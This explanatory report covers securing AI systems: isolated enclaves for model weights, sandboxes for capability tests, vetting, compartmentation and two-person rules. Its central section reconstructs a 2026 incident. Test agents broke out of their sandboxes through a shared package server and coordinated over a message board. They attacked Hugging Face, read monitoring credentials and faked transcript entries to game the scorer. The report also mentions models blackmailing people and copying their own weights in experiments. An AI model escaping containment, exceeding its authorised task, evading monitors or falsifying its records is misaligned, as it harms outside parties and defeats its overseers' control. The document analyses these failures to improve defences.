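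This weakens the case for a cap of 1 megabit per second, since a thief who can stay hidden for years has time to finish a copy that takes 185 days. Requiring signed code looks more promising, because many of these tools depended on running unapproved programs, which an enclave should block. An attacker might still exploit a flaw in approved software.

The volume of data also helps the defender. Spies usually want documents, and a few of those fit easily on any drive, whereas even a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model would take eight trips on a 64-gigabyte drive. But the SL5 draft requires staff to use encrypted physical media to move data between enclaves when it is too large for the cap, and a drive big enough for that could hold an entire model. Encryption protects the drive if someone steals it in transit, but not if malware has already infected the machine that writes or reads it.

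Laboratory researchers regularly demonstrate ways of getting data out of isolated computers through unusual physical signals, but ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker using one. It advises defenders to deal with USB drives and the other known techniques before these theoretical ones. A developer on a limited budget would therefore put strict control of drives and prompt software fixes before radio shielding. The argument is weaker at SL5, because ESET studied malware and its findings would not cover a spy who listens from the building next door without using any.

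### What isolation costs

Fisher, who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, estimates that space meeting ICD 705 costs several times as much as ordinary offices. AI developers may also have to compete with defence firms for the same builders, because the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029 and a January 2025 memorandum requires all SCIFs in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. ODNI's 2010 standard had let existing SCIFs keep following the rules in force when they were last accredited. Fisher reports that contractors already face inflated prices for materials and skilled labour.

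The rules were also written mainly for offices. ODNI wants as few openings in the walls as possible, whereas a data centre needs heavy power lines and a lot of cooling. Thiergart and colleagues accept that SL5 may require an updated ICD 705 and more rules for AI data centres. They have not decided whether an enclave needs its own building or just its own room or rack, how much shielding the racks need, or how separate sites should isolate their power and cooling.

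Training one model across several sites would be disrupted most. The computers in a training run normally exchange updates every few seconds, and for a trillion-parameter model a full set of updates can be as large as the weights themselves. Under a cap of 1 megabit per second, a single exchange would take about half a year. A courier carrying 2 terabytes a day would average about 185 megabits per second, but the sites would still exchange updates only once a day. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by courier as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. A developer that could not make this work would have to fit each training run into one site, which would limit the run's size to what the power and chips there could support.

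The draft allows a company to have a remote office, in San Francisco for instance, as long as it meets the same requirements as the data centre, but nobody could log in from home or from a conference. Working in an enclave would also slow down researchers who study a model's internals. Much of their work is trying something, looking at the result and trying something else, and they would have to get each new program tested and signed before running it.

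Outside researchers would find access harder still. An independent evaluator could not query the model over the internet, because the network has no outside connection. Anyone without the highest of the draft's five clearance levels, including most of the company's staff, needs a continuous escort in a Red Zone, and the company logs everything they do. An evaluator would therefore have to work on site under supervision or rely on employees' results. Either arrangement gives the company more control over what the evaluator sees. The draft also leaves open how to screen non-US citizens and how to handle offices abroad, both of which matter in a field that recruits worldwide.

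The SL5 draft would also have the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify that the facility meets the standard, whereas under ICD 705 the accrediting official answers to an intelligence agency. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation, but leave the question open.

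## Isolated environments for testing AI models

Besides enclaves meant to protect model weights from theft, developers need closed environments that contain a running model while they test its capabilities. They usually use a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that carries out the actions a model chooses, such as running a program or editing a file, and limits what those actions can affect.

To find out whether a model can break into computers, a company has to let it try. It also has to switch off the filters that would block such requests from the public, because they would hide what the model can do. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests without these filters so that it could measure each model's full ability and decide which safeguards the public version needed. Running such tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment, is meant to make them safe.

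OpenAI designed its sandboxes to block uncontrolled outbound traffic and to let staff trace network activity to a particular run. It also meant to keep agents apart from each other in most tests. Many tasks require agents to install software, so OpenAI provided a shared internal server that fetched software packages from the internet for them. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, pointed out in a CNN report carried by the US broadcaster KRDO that the sandbox was not completely cut off from the internet.

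### Why containing a model differs from guarding a secret

Air gaps around classified documents and stored model weights fail when a spy or a careless employee carries something across, but a model under test can examine the boundary itself. A company may also run thousands of copies of the model at once. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular weak point, the chance that at least one of 20,000 independent runs will find it is 86% (1 − 0.9999^20,000).

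Models differ in how hard they look for ways around a sandbox's limits. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said that earlier systems tended to stop when they met those limits, whereas one recent model kept looking for ways past them. Cybersecurity tests are especially awkward because they measure the same skills that a model would need to escape the sandbox.

The limits on outgoing data that protect model weights do little to contain an agent. While still running on the company's own computers, an agent can do harm outside by sending commands, which are short enough to fit within even a strict cap.

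### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their sandboxes during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, reconstructs what the agents did and why. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on it for six days at OpenAI's offices.

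In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some that were stuck looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another on the package server. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

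| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message on the package server, asking other agents for a missing file | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | Responders followed up an alert and traced it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
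| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Found the break-in, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | – |
| 10–13 July | Found leaked Hugging Face credentials, ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories | – |
| 16–17 July | – | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer after it disclosed an intrusion |
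| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | Investigated a new alert, began stopping the tests, linked them to Hugging Face and told the public |
| 23–29 July | – | Shut down the research model and its close relatives |

OpenAI's technical report describes agents hunting for answers to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings within hours of setting up the July message board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject strings obtained by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. A designer who assumed that an agent would stop exploring once it had the answer would have misjudged these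 agents.

Rules did not stop the agents either. They were instructed to use only the specified flaw, and some wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it.

### Four missed chances to stop

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The internal team's observations from late May did not reach the leaders who handled the July response. On 27 June, an alert came within a day of the agents gaining administrator access. The responders correctly worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's report gives no reason for that decision.

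On 5 July, responders treated the problem as a break-in to one server. They closed the route they knew about and cleared the message board in the process. The tests resumed two days later, and within about a day agents were back on the internet. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack 55 days after they first reached the internet through the server. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

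The fourth chance came during the attack, when a warning from OpenAI's own monitoring might have limited the damage, but no warning came until 19 July. By the end of that day, agents had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An intruder with those credentials may be able to stop the monitoring from detecting them, as well as get past the barriers.

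Agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done, a problem that investigators of a physical failure such as a burst pipe do not face. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the cases they spotted were small experiments aimed at the automatic scorer. They saw no sign that an agent had erased its past actions, but they could not rule it out.

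### OpenAI's lessons and the older principles

Most of the lessons OpenAI reports would be familiar to a nuclear engineer or the security officer of a classified site. The first is that every security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls, a principle known as defence in depth. The earlier controls were not independent because a single package server supplied software, stood between the agents and the internet, and gave the agents a place to leave messages. When agents subverted the server, they defeated both the barrier to the internet and the barriers between sandboxes, a common-cause failure. OpenAI's new design has one set of network controls at the sandbox and another in the surrounding computer cluster, and is meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own boundaries.

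OpenAI also reaffirmed least privilege, the rule that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. Compartmentation applies the same idea to secrets. Before July, many test runs shared credentials for the package server, so whatever one agent could do with them, others could too. OpenAI removed those credentials from new runs after the July outage, and later removed the server from the environment.

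In addition to the configuration checks RAND expects at SL3, OpenAI wants its own models to attack the sandboxes regularly. One reason is that several routine changes, each harmless alone, can together open a gap. The method should scale well, but it depends on the testing model being about as good at finding gaps as the model the sandbox has to contain.

The last of these lessons is unity of command, the military principle that one commander has authority over everyone working towards an objective. OpenAI is bringing security, safety and alignment staff under one incident plan, which will specify who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. Staff now receive the most severe alerts at any hour, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A SCIF has a comparable rule about how quickly guards must respond to an alarm.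 If OpenAI's rule had applied in June, staff would have had to pause the evaluation, because the alert was genuine.

The new arrangements were soon tested on 20 September, when an agent on an ordinary search task reached a public chatbot through a network service that its sandbox had left open. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), a Chinese account of the episode, the monitoring system raised its highest alert about 12 minutes after the first reply from outside, and a person was investigating three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff were confused about whether the run had stopped. They took two and a half hours to end it, as Stan (2026) also reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. Another monitoring system, designed to catch that kind of traffic, did not cover this training environment.

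OpenAI had cut the time it took to notice an escape from weeks to minutes, at least in this case, but had not made sure it could act on the warning. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), the company paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in three months.

### Reliance on written reasoning

OpenAI is also greatly expanding its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Some of that performance may be due to hindsight, because OpenAI had this incident in mind when it improved the monitor it used to review past runs. An alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they did not do in June.

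The method assumes that a model's written reasoning reveals what the model is doing. Research, including work at Anthropic, has found that it does not always do so (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). In this incident it did, since the agents openly discussed their attempts at deception and seemed to expect the scorer to ignore their reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI research suggesting that more capable models will be harder to monitor this way, partly because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that several properties that make frontier models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute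 had expected.

### What the investigations left out

Forlini criticised OpenAI's technical report for omitting the agents' exact prompt and for giving less technical evidence than Hugging Face's account, which included lines of code. The report also quoted hardly any of the agents' messages, although OpenAI included several in the summary it published the same day.

A more serious objection, made by Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, is that OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they could see. Three people had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had no access to the model behind most of the attack, and they relied heavily for their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They found errors in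 Sol's work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI responded to some of the investigators' complaints by inviting them back twice and giving them a much fuller set of transcripts, which changed their understanding of the agents' aims. Their account of how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July is therefore fairly strong. They also checked it by tracing a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them.

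OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the outside review would not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. The period it covered included 27 June, but its questions were about the agents, so no outsider has published an examination of why staff let the evaluation continue. That question matters at least as much for preventing a repeat as the technical flaws do. A board of inquiry into a lost submarine would interview the officers as well as study the hull. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its process.

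### Safeguards inside the company

OpenAI's safeguards for the public did not apply to the research model, which did most of the damage, because customers never had access to it and OpenAI did not intend to release it. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, October 2026), Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, warns that models inside AI companies have not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought this may have been a factor in some recent incidents but did not name one.

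OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left safeguards off during the ExploitGym runs. Anthropic acknowledged that its Claude models were running without the monitoring and filters used on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. Both admissions concern tests, so they do not show how often employees use unprotected models for everyday work.

The need to measure a model's full ability justifies only some of these omissions. A filter that blocks attacks would distort the result, but a monitor that alerts a person need not affect the score unless that person stops the run. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the automatic reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding its public coding product could cut agents' tendency to attack outside their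 task to under 1% of the level seen with its lighter test set-up. OpenAI ran these tests itself, after the event, but they suggest that it had useful protection available and did not apply it where models were most likely to misbehave.

OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning of every model connected to tools, including during training and testing. Its earlier monitoring concentrated on employees' use of models for coding.

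### How often containment fails

The Hugging Face incident shows that a model without direct internet access is not necessarily isolated, because any service it can reach may become a way out. The September escape shows that the same developer can close one such route and miss another. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The limited evidence supports this, since in June the controls raised an alarm but people let the run continue.

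This evidence does not give a failure rate. The 1,200 agents on the message board show how far one failure spread, and dividing them by the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched would wrongly treat them as independent trials. Most of the 1,200 ran on the same model, all of them shared a server, and the first to join made it easier for others to follow.

Incident counts are also a poor measure of how well companies isolate their models, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will report more incidents than one that does not, even if its sandboxes are better. Kahn reports that by late September OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more cases of agents taking unauthorised actions on the internet. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The cases also differ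 in kind, and not all of them involved a model breaking out of a sandbox. At Irregular, an outside firm that tests models, OpenAI says that a configuration error connected the test to the internet, and a model attacked a real website whose address happened to match that of a fictional target.

OpenAI has published a chart of how often agents probed their surroundings during part of one training run, but the chart doesn't measure how often they escaped. OpenAI's records may also understate the attempts. When the company looked back after the September escape, it found earlier attempts through the same network service, some of which its monitoring had rated as less serious than they were.

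## Vetting and need-to-know access

An isolated network keeps out outsiders, but insiders already have access. Governments deal with insiders mainly through vetting, which means checking people before and after they get access, and compartmentation, which limits how much each person can see. AI developers have started to copy both practices, and some writers want to apply them to AI models too.

### How a security clearance works

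People in the United States cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. As RAND explains, a government agency must sponsor the applicant for work that requires classified information. The applicant, who must be a US citizen, fills in a long form called the SF-86, which asks about past addresses, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, for more sensitive posts, interview the applicant and people who know them. According to RAND, the qualities under review are loyalty, character, trustworthiness and reliability.

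An official called an adjudicator then weighs the findings against a common set of guidelines. Debts count against a recruit, for example, because someone short of money is easier to bribe. According to the US government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, an agency may let a recruit start work after a preliminary decision, before the investigation is complete.

A favourable vetting decision makes a person eligible for access but does not grant it. To see a file, the person also needs a work-related reason, known as a need to know.

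For decades, agencies repeated background investigations only every five years or more. Most positions now come under continuous vetting, which routinely checks for new information that might change the original decision, such as an arrest. Agencies therefore learn of problems sooner, but only if the problems leave a record, which a quiet meeting with a foreign intelligence officer usually does not.

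### What compartmentation limits and what it costs

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, and wanted each worker to know only what the job required. Most of the people enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what it was for, so they could reveal little.

The physicist Richard Feynman later described two harms of this policy. Staff at Oak Ridge did not know that uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction with far less material than a bomb needs, and they stored it dangerously until the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain. At Los Alamos, young technicians doing calculations finished three problems in nine months without being told what the work was for. Once they knew, they finished nine in three months, partly because they began to invent better methods. Both accounts are Feynman's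 own recollections, but the Oak Ridge story is a clear case of secrecy creating a safety hazard.

Scientists at Los Alamos could talk to one another more freely than workers elsewhere. Two physicists there, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, told the Soviet Union how the plutonium bomb worked, and a machinist, David Greenglass, passed on sketches of some of its parts. Fuchs would have seen the part of the design he betrayed even under strict compartmentation, because he worked on it directly. Vetting had already failed, because the Americans relied on a British clearance for Fuchs even though British files contained reports that he was a communist.

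### What the nuclear reliability programme adds

A security clearance is mainly about whether someone might betray secrets. The US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons, also assesses whether they are currently fit for the job. Besides a clearance, it requires a review of medical and personnel records, an interview with a responsible officer, and drug testing. The person, their supervisors and their colleagues must then report anything that might affect the person's judgement, from heavy drinking to a new prescription. A commander can take someone off nuclear duty at once and let them return when the problem has passed.

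Between 1975 and 1990, the military withdrew certification from a few per cent of these people each year. All of them had passed the entry checks, so the figure is good evidence that a single check goes out of date. Nobody can say how many accidents the removals prevented. The programme also depends on people reporting themselves and their friends, and they are less likely to do so if they think a report will end a career.

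### Insiders who passed the checks

Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira all held Top Secret clearances and worked under a need-to-know rule, but they could open far more on their networks than their jobs required. Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks in 2010. Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, took a large archive of documents in 2013. He had worked as a systems administrator, a job that can give access to files the holder has no need to read. Teixeira, who maintained computer systems for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts, posted secrets on Discord until his arrest in April 2023.

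The Air Force's inspector general found that Teixeira's colleagues had noticed him several times looking at intelligence unconnected with his work. Some deliberately did not report everything they knew, and a full report could have ended the leaks months earlier. This is worrying for any scheme that relies on colleagues to notice and report problems, as the nuclear programme does.

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan describe similar failures in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), which draws on cases from nuclear sites, laboratories and bodyguard units. They warn organisations against assuming that background checks will solve the problem or that managers will read warning signs correctly. One case is Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001. He had a history of serious mental illness. Another is Leonid Smirnov, a long-serving worker at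 a Russian nuclear plant, who in 1992 stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in amounts too small for the plant's accounting system to detect. Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which protection failed, so the guide can show how insiders succeed but not how often checks stop them.

### What a count of caught spies leaves out

The Pentagon's personnel security research centre has collected cases of espionage by Americans dating back to 1947. Its 2017 study by Katherine Herbig covered 209 people, most of whom held a clearance when they began spying. People without a clearance rarely have secrets to sell, so this majority doesn't show that vetting fails. A fair test would compare vetted and unvetted people with the same access, which no government is likely to do.

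The count also omits two groups of people. Some applicants would have become spies if they had not been turned away, and some spies are never caught. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied on and off for more than 20 years before his arrest, and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency for about 16. If the number of spies is steady and each has the same chance of arrest in any year, then

active spies = arrests per year ÷ annual chance of arrest

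Three arrests a year would be consistent with 30 active spies if each has a 10% chance of being caught that year, or with 150 if the chance is 2%. An increase in arrests could mean that there are more spies or that investigators have improved. Spies who get caught are probably less careful than the rest, so investigators who use a profile based on them may focus on the wrong people.

### Vetting at AI developers

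In November 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a Financial Times report on security at the largest technology companies. OpenAI had hired from the CIA and added turnstiles and closed-off areas to its offices. Anthropic had brought in people from US intelligence agencies to look for threats among its employees. Meta kept its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents needed approval to visit.

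In its stock-market filing, Anthropic says it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities, and warns that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure staff after they join. The hiring shows that developers take the threat seriously, but provides little evidence about whether their vetting works.

The draft SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, has a more formal scheme that gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custody of model weights. All staff fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government form but limited to sources that a private company may lawfully consult. At the top two levels, the company also interviews candidates and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and watches staff more closely at higher levels.

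Staff obligations also increase with SenL level. SenL-3 staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. SenL-4 staff must give notice of travel, and SenL-5 staff accept restrictions that continue after they leave. A company may grant provisional access before vetting is complete, as government agencies do, but only with extra safeguards.

Private vetting may not be enough against the most capable states, so the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later version of the vetting rules, offers developers two options. The first is a formal partnership in which government investigators and adjudicators would vet staff. This would give the strongest assurance but might require new legislation. The second is for companies to run the five-level scheme without the government, though it would work much better if the government shared information with them.

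### What a private employer may not check

US law limits how closely a company can imitate a clearance:

- **Lie detectors.** The Employee Polygraph Protection Act stops most private employers from testing applicants, and allows tests of existing staff only in narrow circumstances.
- **Health.** Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, employers may not ask medical questions before making a job offer. Later questions to employees must relate to the job and serve a business necessity, so a company could not simply copy the nuclear programme's medical supervision.
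- **Citizenship.** Employers generally may not restrict a job to US citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.
- **Private accounts and biometrics.** California generally bars employers from demanding passwords to personal social media. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans.

The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* includes the question of how far the laws of those two states let developers monitor their staff. California, where several of the leading developers are based, also does not enforce most non-compete agreements. A departing SenL-5 employee could usually join a rival but would still have to keep the old employer's secrets.

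Losing the polygraph may not matter much. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, ten of them spies. A test set to catch eight of the ten would also flag almost 1,600 innocent people. Any check for a rare offence has this problem, including software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff, so a developer needs a fair way to clear the people it wrongly suspects.

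Lack of information is a more serious handicap. A company cannot search counterintelligence files, so it may hire someone whom a government already suspects.

### Ideas that leak through talk and screens

Vetting is especially important for research ideas because people carry them in their heads. A RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on protecting such ideas lists 44 ways of obtaining them without permission. Six are additions to RAND's earlier work on model weights. They include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing a secret out of someone in conversation and learning it from a former employee. The experts consulted for the report worried most about human contact of this kind, and thought that former employees could help even an amateur obtain secrets. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may also reveal one team's secrets to another.

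The main proposed defence is compartmentation. In a hypothetical example used to illustrate it, a researcher named Dr. Chen chooses training data and needs to know how that data affects a secret training recipe that belongs to another team.

| RAND level for ideas | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What an attacker who takes over her account can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She reads the full recipe in the other team's files | Every team's files |
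| 2 | Her manager asks the other team, which sends a summary | Her own team's files and the summary |
| 3 | A researcher cleared for the recipe writes a summary without the secret details, and the system logs the transfer | The same, but unusual requests raise an alert |
| 4 | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden marker | The same, but investigators can trace a leaked copy to her |
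| 5 | Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it between separate buildings | No network route to the other team's secrets |

Level 2 brings the largest gain for the least effort, because routinely asking who needs the recipe keeps it from most employees. But the example shows how the system is supposed to work, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not test it. If an idea is short, even a careful summary may reveal much of it.

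The upper levels would affect staff's personal lives as well as their work. At level 4, staff must report certain relationships, take compulsory holidays so that someone else can spot irregularities, and follow strict rules on foreign travel. The company may also plant false information to identify leakers. Level 5 bans remote work on the protected ideas and may require people to live on site. It also bars staff in the most sensitive compartments from working in any other, which is a serious problem in AI research because people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

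Experts largely agreed that strict measures would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the ideas being protected were valuable enough to justify them. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential for defending against states.

### Treating AI models as insiders

An AI agent that can read a company's code and run programs has the kind of access that makes a person an insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should treat such an agent as an insider. Many US rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so insider programmes may not cover AI models, even though such models already run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

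Some misconduct by trusted employees has a counterpart in AI. Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, denied the city administrative control over parts of its network. In experiments, AI models have sabotaged tasks, blackmailed people and tried to copy their own weights. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in contrived tests does not show what models will do in normal use. They want agencies to test each model in the circumstances of its intended job, monitor it continuously, and add controls that prevent harm if the model evades both. They also want rules on which behaviour would lead to a model losing its access.

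Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar case to businesses in October in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He argues that a model can be an insider risk without being malicious, because it can make mistakes or an attacker can take control of it. His central rule is that permissions must be enforced outside the model, where it cannot change them. He adds that no model should be the only check on its own work, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. Microsoft sells security software and would profit from this advice, but the advice rests on principles that security engineers have used since the 1970s.

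Several of the practices work at least as well for models as for people. If each agent has its own identity, a company can see what it did and cut it off without stopping the others. Before the Hugging Face incident, many runs of OpenAI's test agents shared credentials instead. Least privilege is also easier to apply to agents, because a company can give an agent access for one task and withdraw it afterwards without offending anyone. The company can also log everything the agent does and give the same model thousands of staged opportunities to misbehave. An agent that works for several teams should be able to open only what the person instructing it may see, or it will carry secrets between compartments.

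Background checks do not carry over to models, which have no former neighbours or bank records to investigate. The nearest equivalent is a record of the model's training, but Nadella points out that nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to particular training data. Loyalty is just as hard to judge. An adjudicator can check what people say against years of independent evidence about how they have lived, but a developer has mostly the model's own outputs, and a model with a secret loyalty could produce reassuring ones.

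Deterrence is also doubtful. The prospect of prison or a ruined career restrains many people, but there is no good reason to expect a comparable threat to restrain a model. Wrongly trusting a model is also a more serious mistake than wrongly trusting one employee, because every copy of the model may have the same flaw. Each new version is in effect a new recruit, so it needs fresh tests.

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. This reasonably describes the damage an insider could do, but it is misleading about the remedies. With models, developers will have to rely much less on deciding which ones deserve trust and much more on limiting what any of them can do.

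### Secrecy and safety concerns

Measures that stop spies from taking information out can also stop employees from warning people about a danger. In a 2024 open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety and security committee, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported.

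*OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal. Aschenbrenner said that he sent the board a memo criticising the company's cybersecurity, and that OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking information, which he said was not secret. OpenAI had not responded to his account more than a week later.

The argument returned in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy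 swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons.

The three researchers published a joint letter and gave separate accounts. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter said Balesni had taken care to remove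 sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

The letter also denied that the three had leaked to the press concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. It warned that the dismissals were making other employees afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use them to justify giving outside auditors less access.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending themselves. If Wang's account is correct, OpenAI left her with access she no longer needed, contrary to the principle of least privilege. Korbak's case shows that staff who inform an outside evaluator need written rules about what they may disclose, to prevent disputes afterwards. Even if OpenAI acted properly, colleagues who don't know what the offence was may decide that it is safest to say nothing.

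Governments that rely on clearances have faced the same problem, because a manager who can withdraw a clearance can use that power to punish a critic. The *Trusted Workforce Policy Index* lists a 2022 directive that lets US officials appeal if they believe they lost a clearance or access in retaliation for whistleblowing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put protected channels for whistleblowers at level 2 of their scale, so a company following their scale would have them before introducing formal compartments. An AI developer that adopts strict vetting should similarly let staff appeal to someone outside the management chain. Otherwise, the people best placed to notice a safety problem could lose their access for reporting it.

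## Two-person rules

Vetting sometimes clears the wrong person, and people who deserve their clearance still make mistakes. A two-person rule limits the damage by requiring a second authorised person for any sensitive act. A thief then has to recruit or deceive a colleague. Two locks on a door, for example, keep out a lone thief even if neither keyholder understands what is behind it. The rule may also expose mistakes, but only if the second person knows what the act should look like. If both people misread a label, for instance, neither will notice the error.

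### The rule for nuclear weapons

The US Air Force calls its version the two-person concept, which applies in areas called no-lone zones. The concept's stated purpose has become more modest. In *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (U.S. Air Force, 2013), it was to make sure that a lone individual could not perform an incorrect or unauthorised act on a nuclear weapon. In the later instruction (U.S. Air Force, 2020), it is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act.

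Under the two-person rule, both people must have passed the military's reliability programme, completed nuclear safety training and been assigned to the task. They must know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* adds that each must be positioned to see what the other is doing. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and the guard who controls the entrance cannot count as the partner of someone inside. A visitor without the qualifications, such as an electrician, needs two escorts, so a one-person job requires three people.

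A team member who sees the other do something wrong must step in at once and report it. The U.S. Air Force counts it as a violation whenever a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing happened. This definition is useful for judging the practice because such lapses are much more common than sabotage and commanders can count them.

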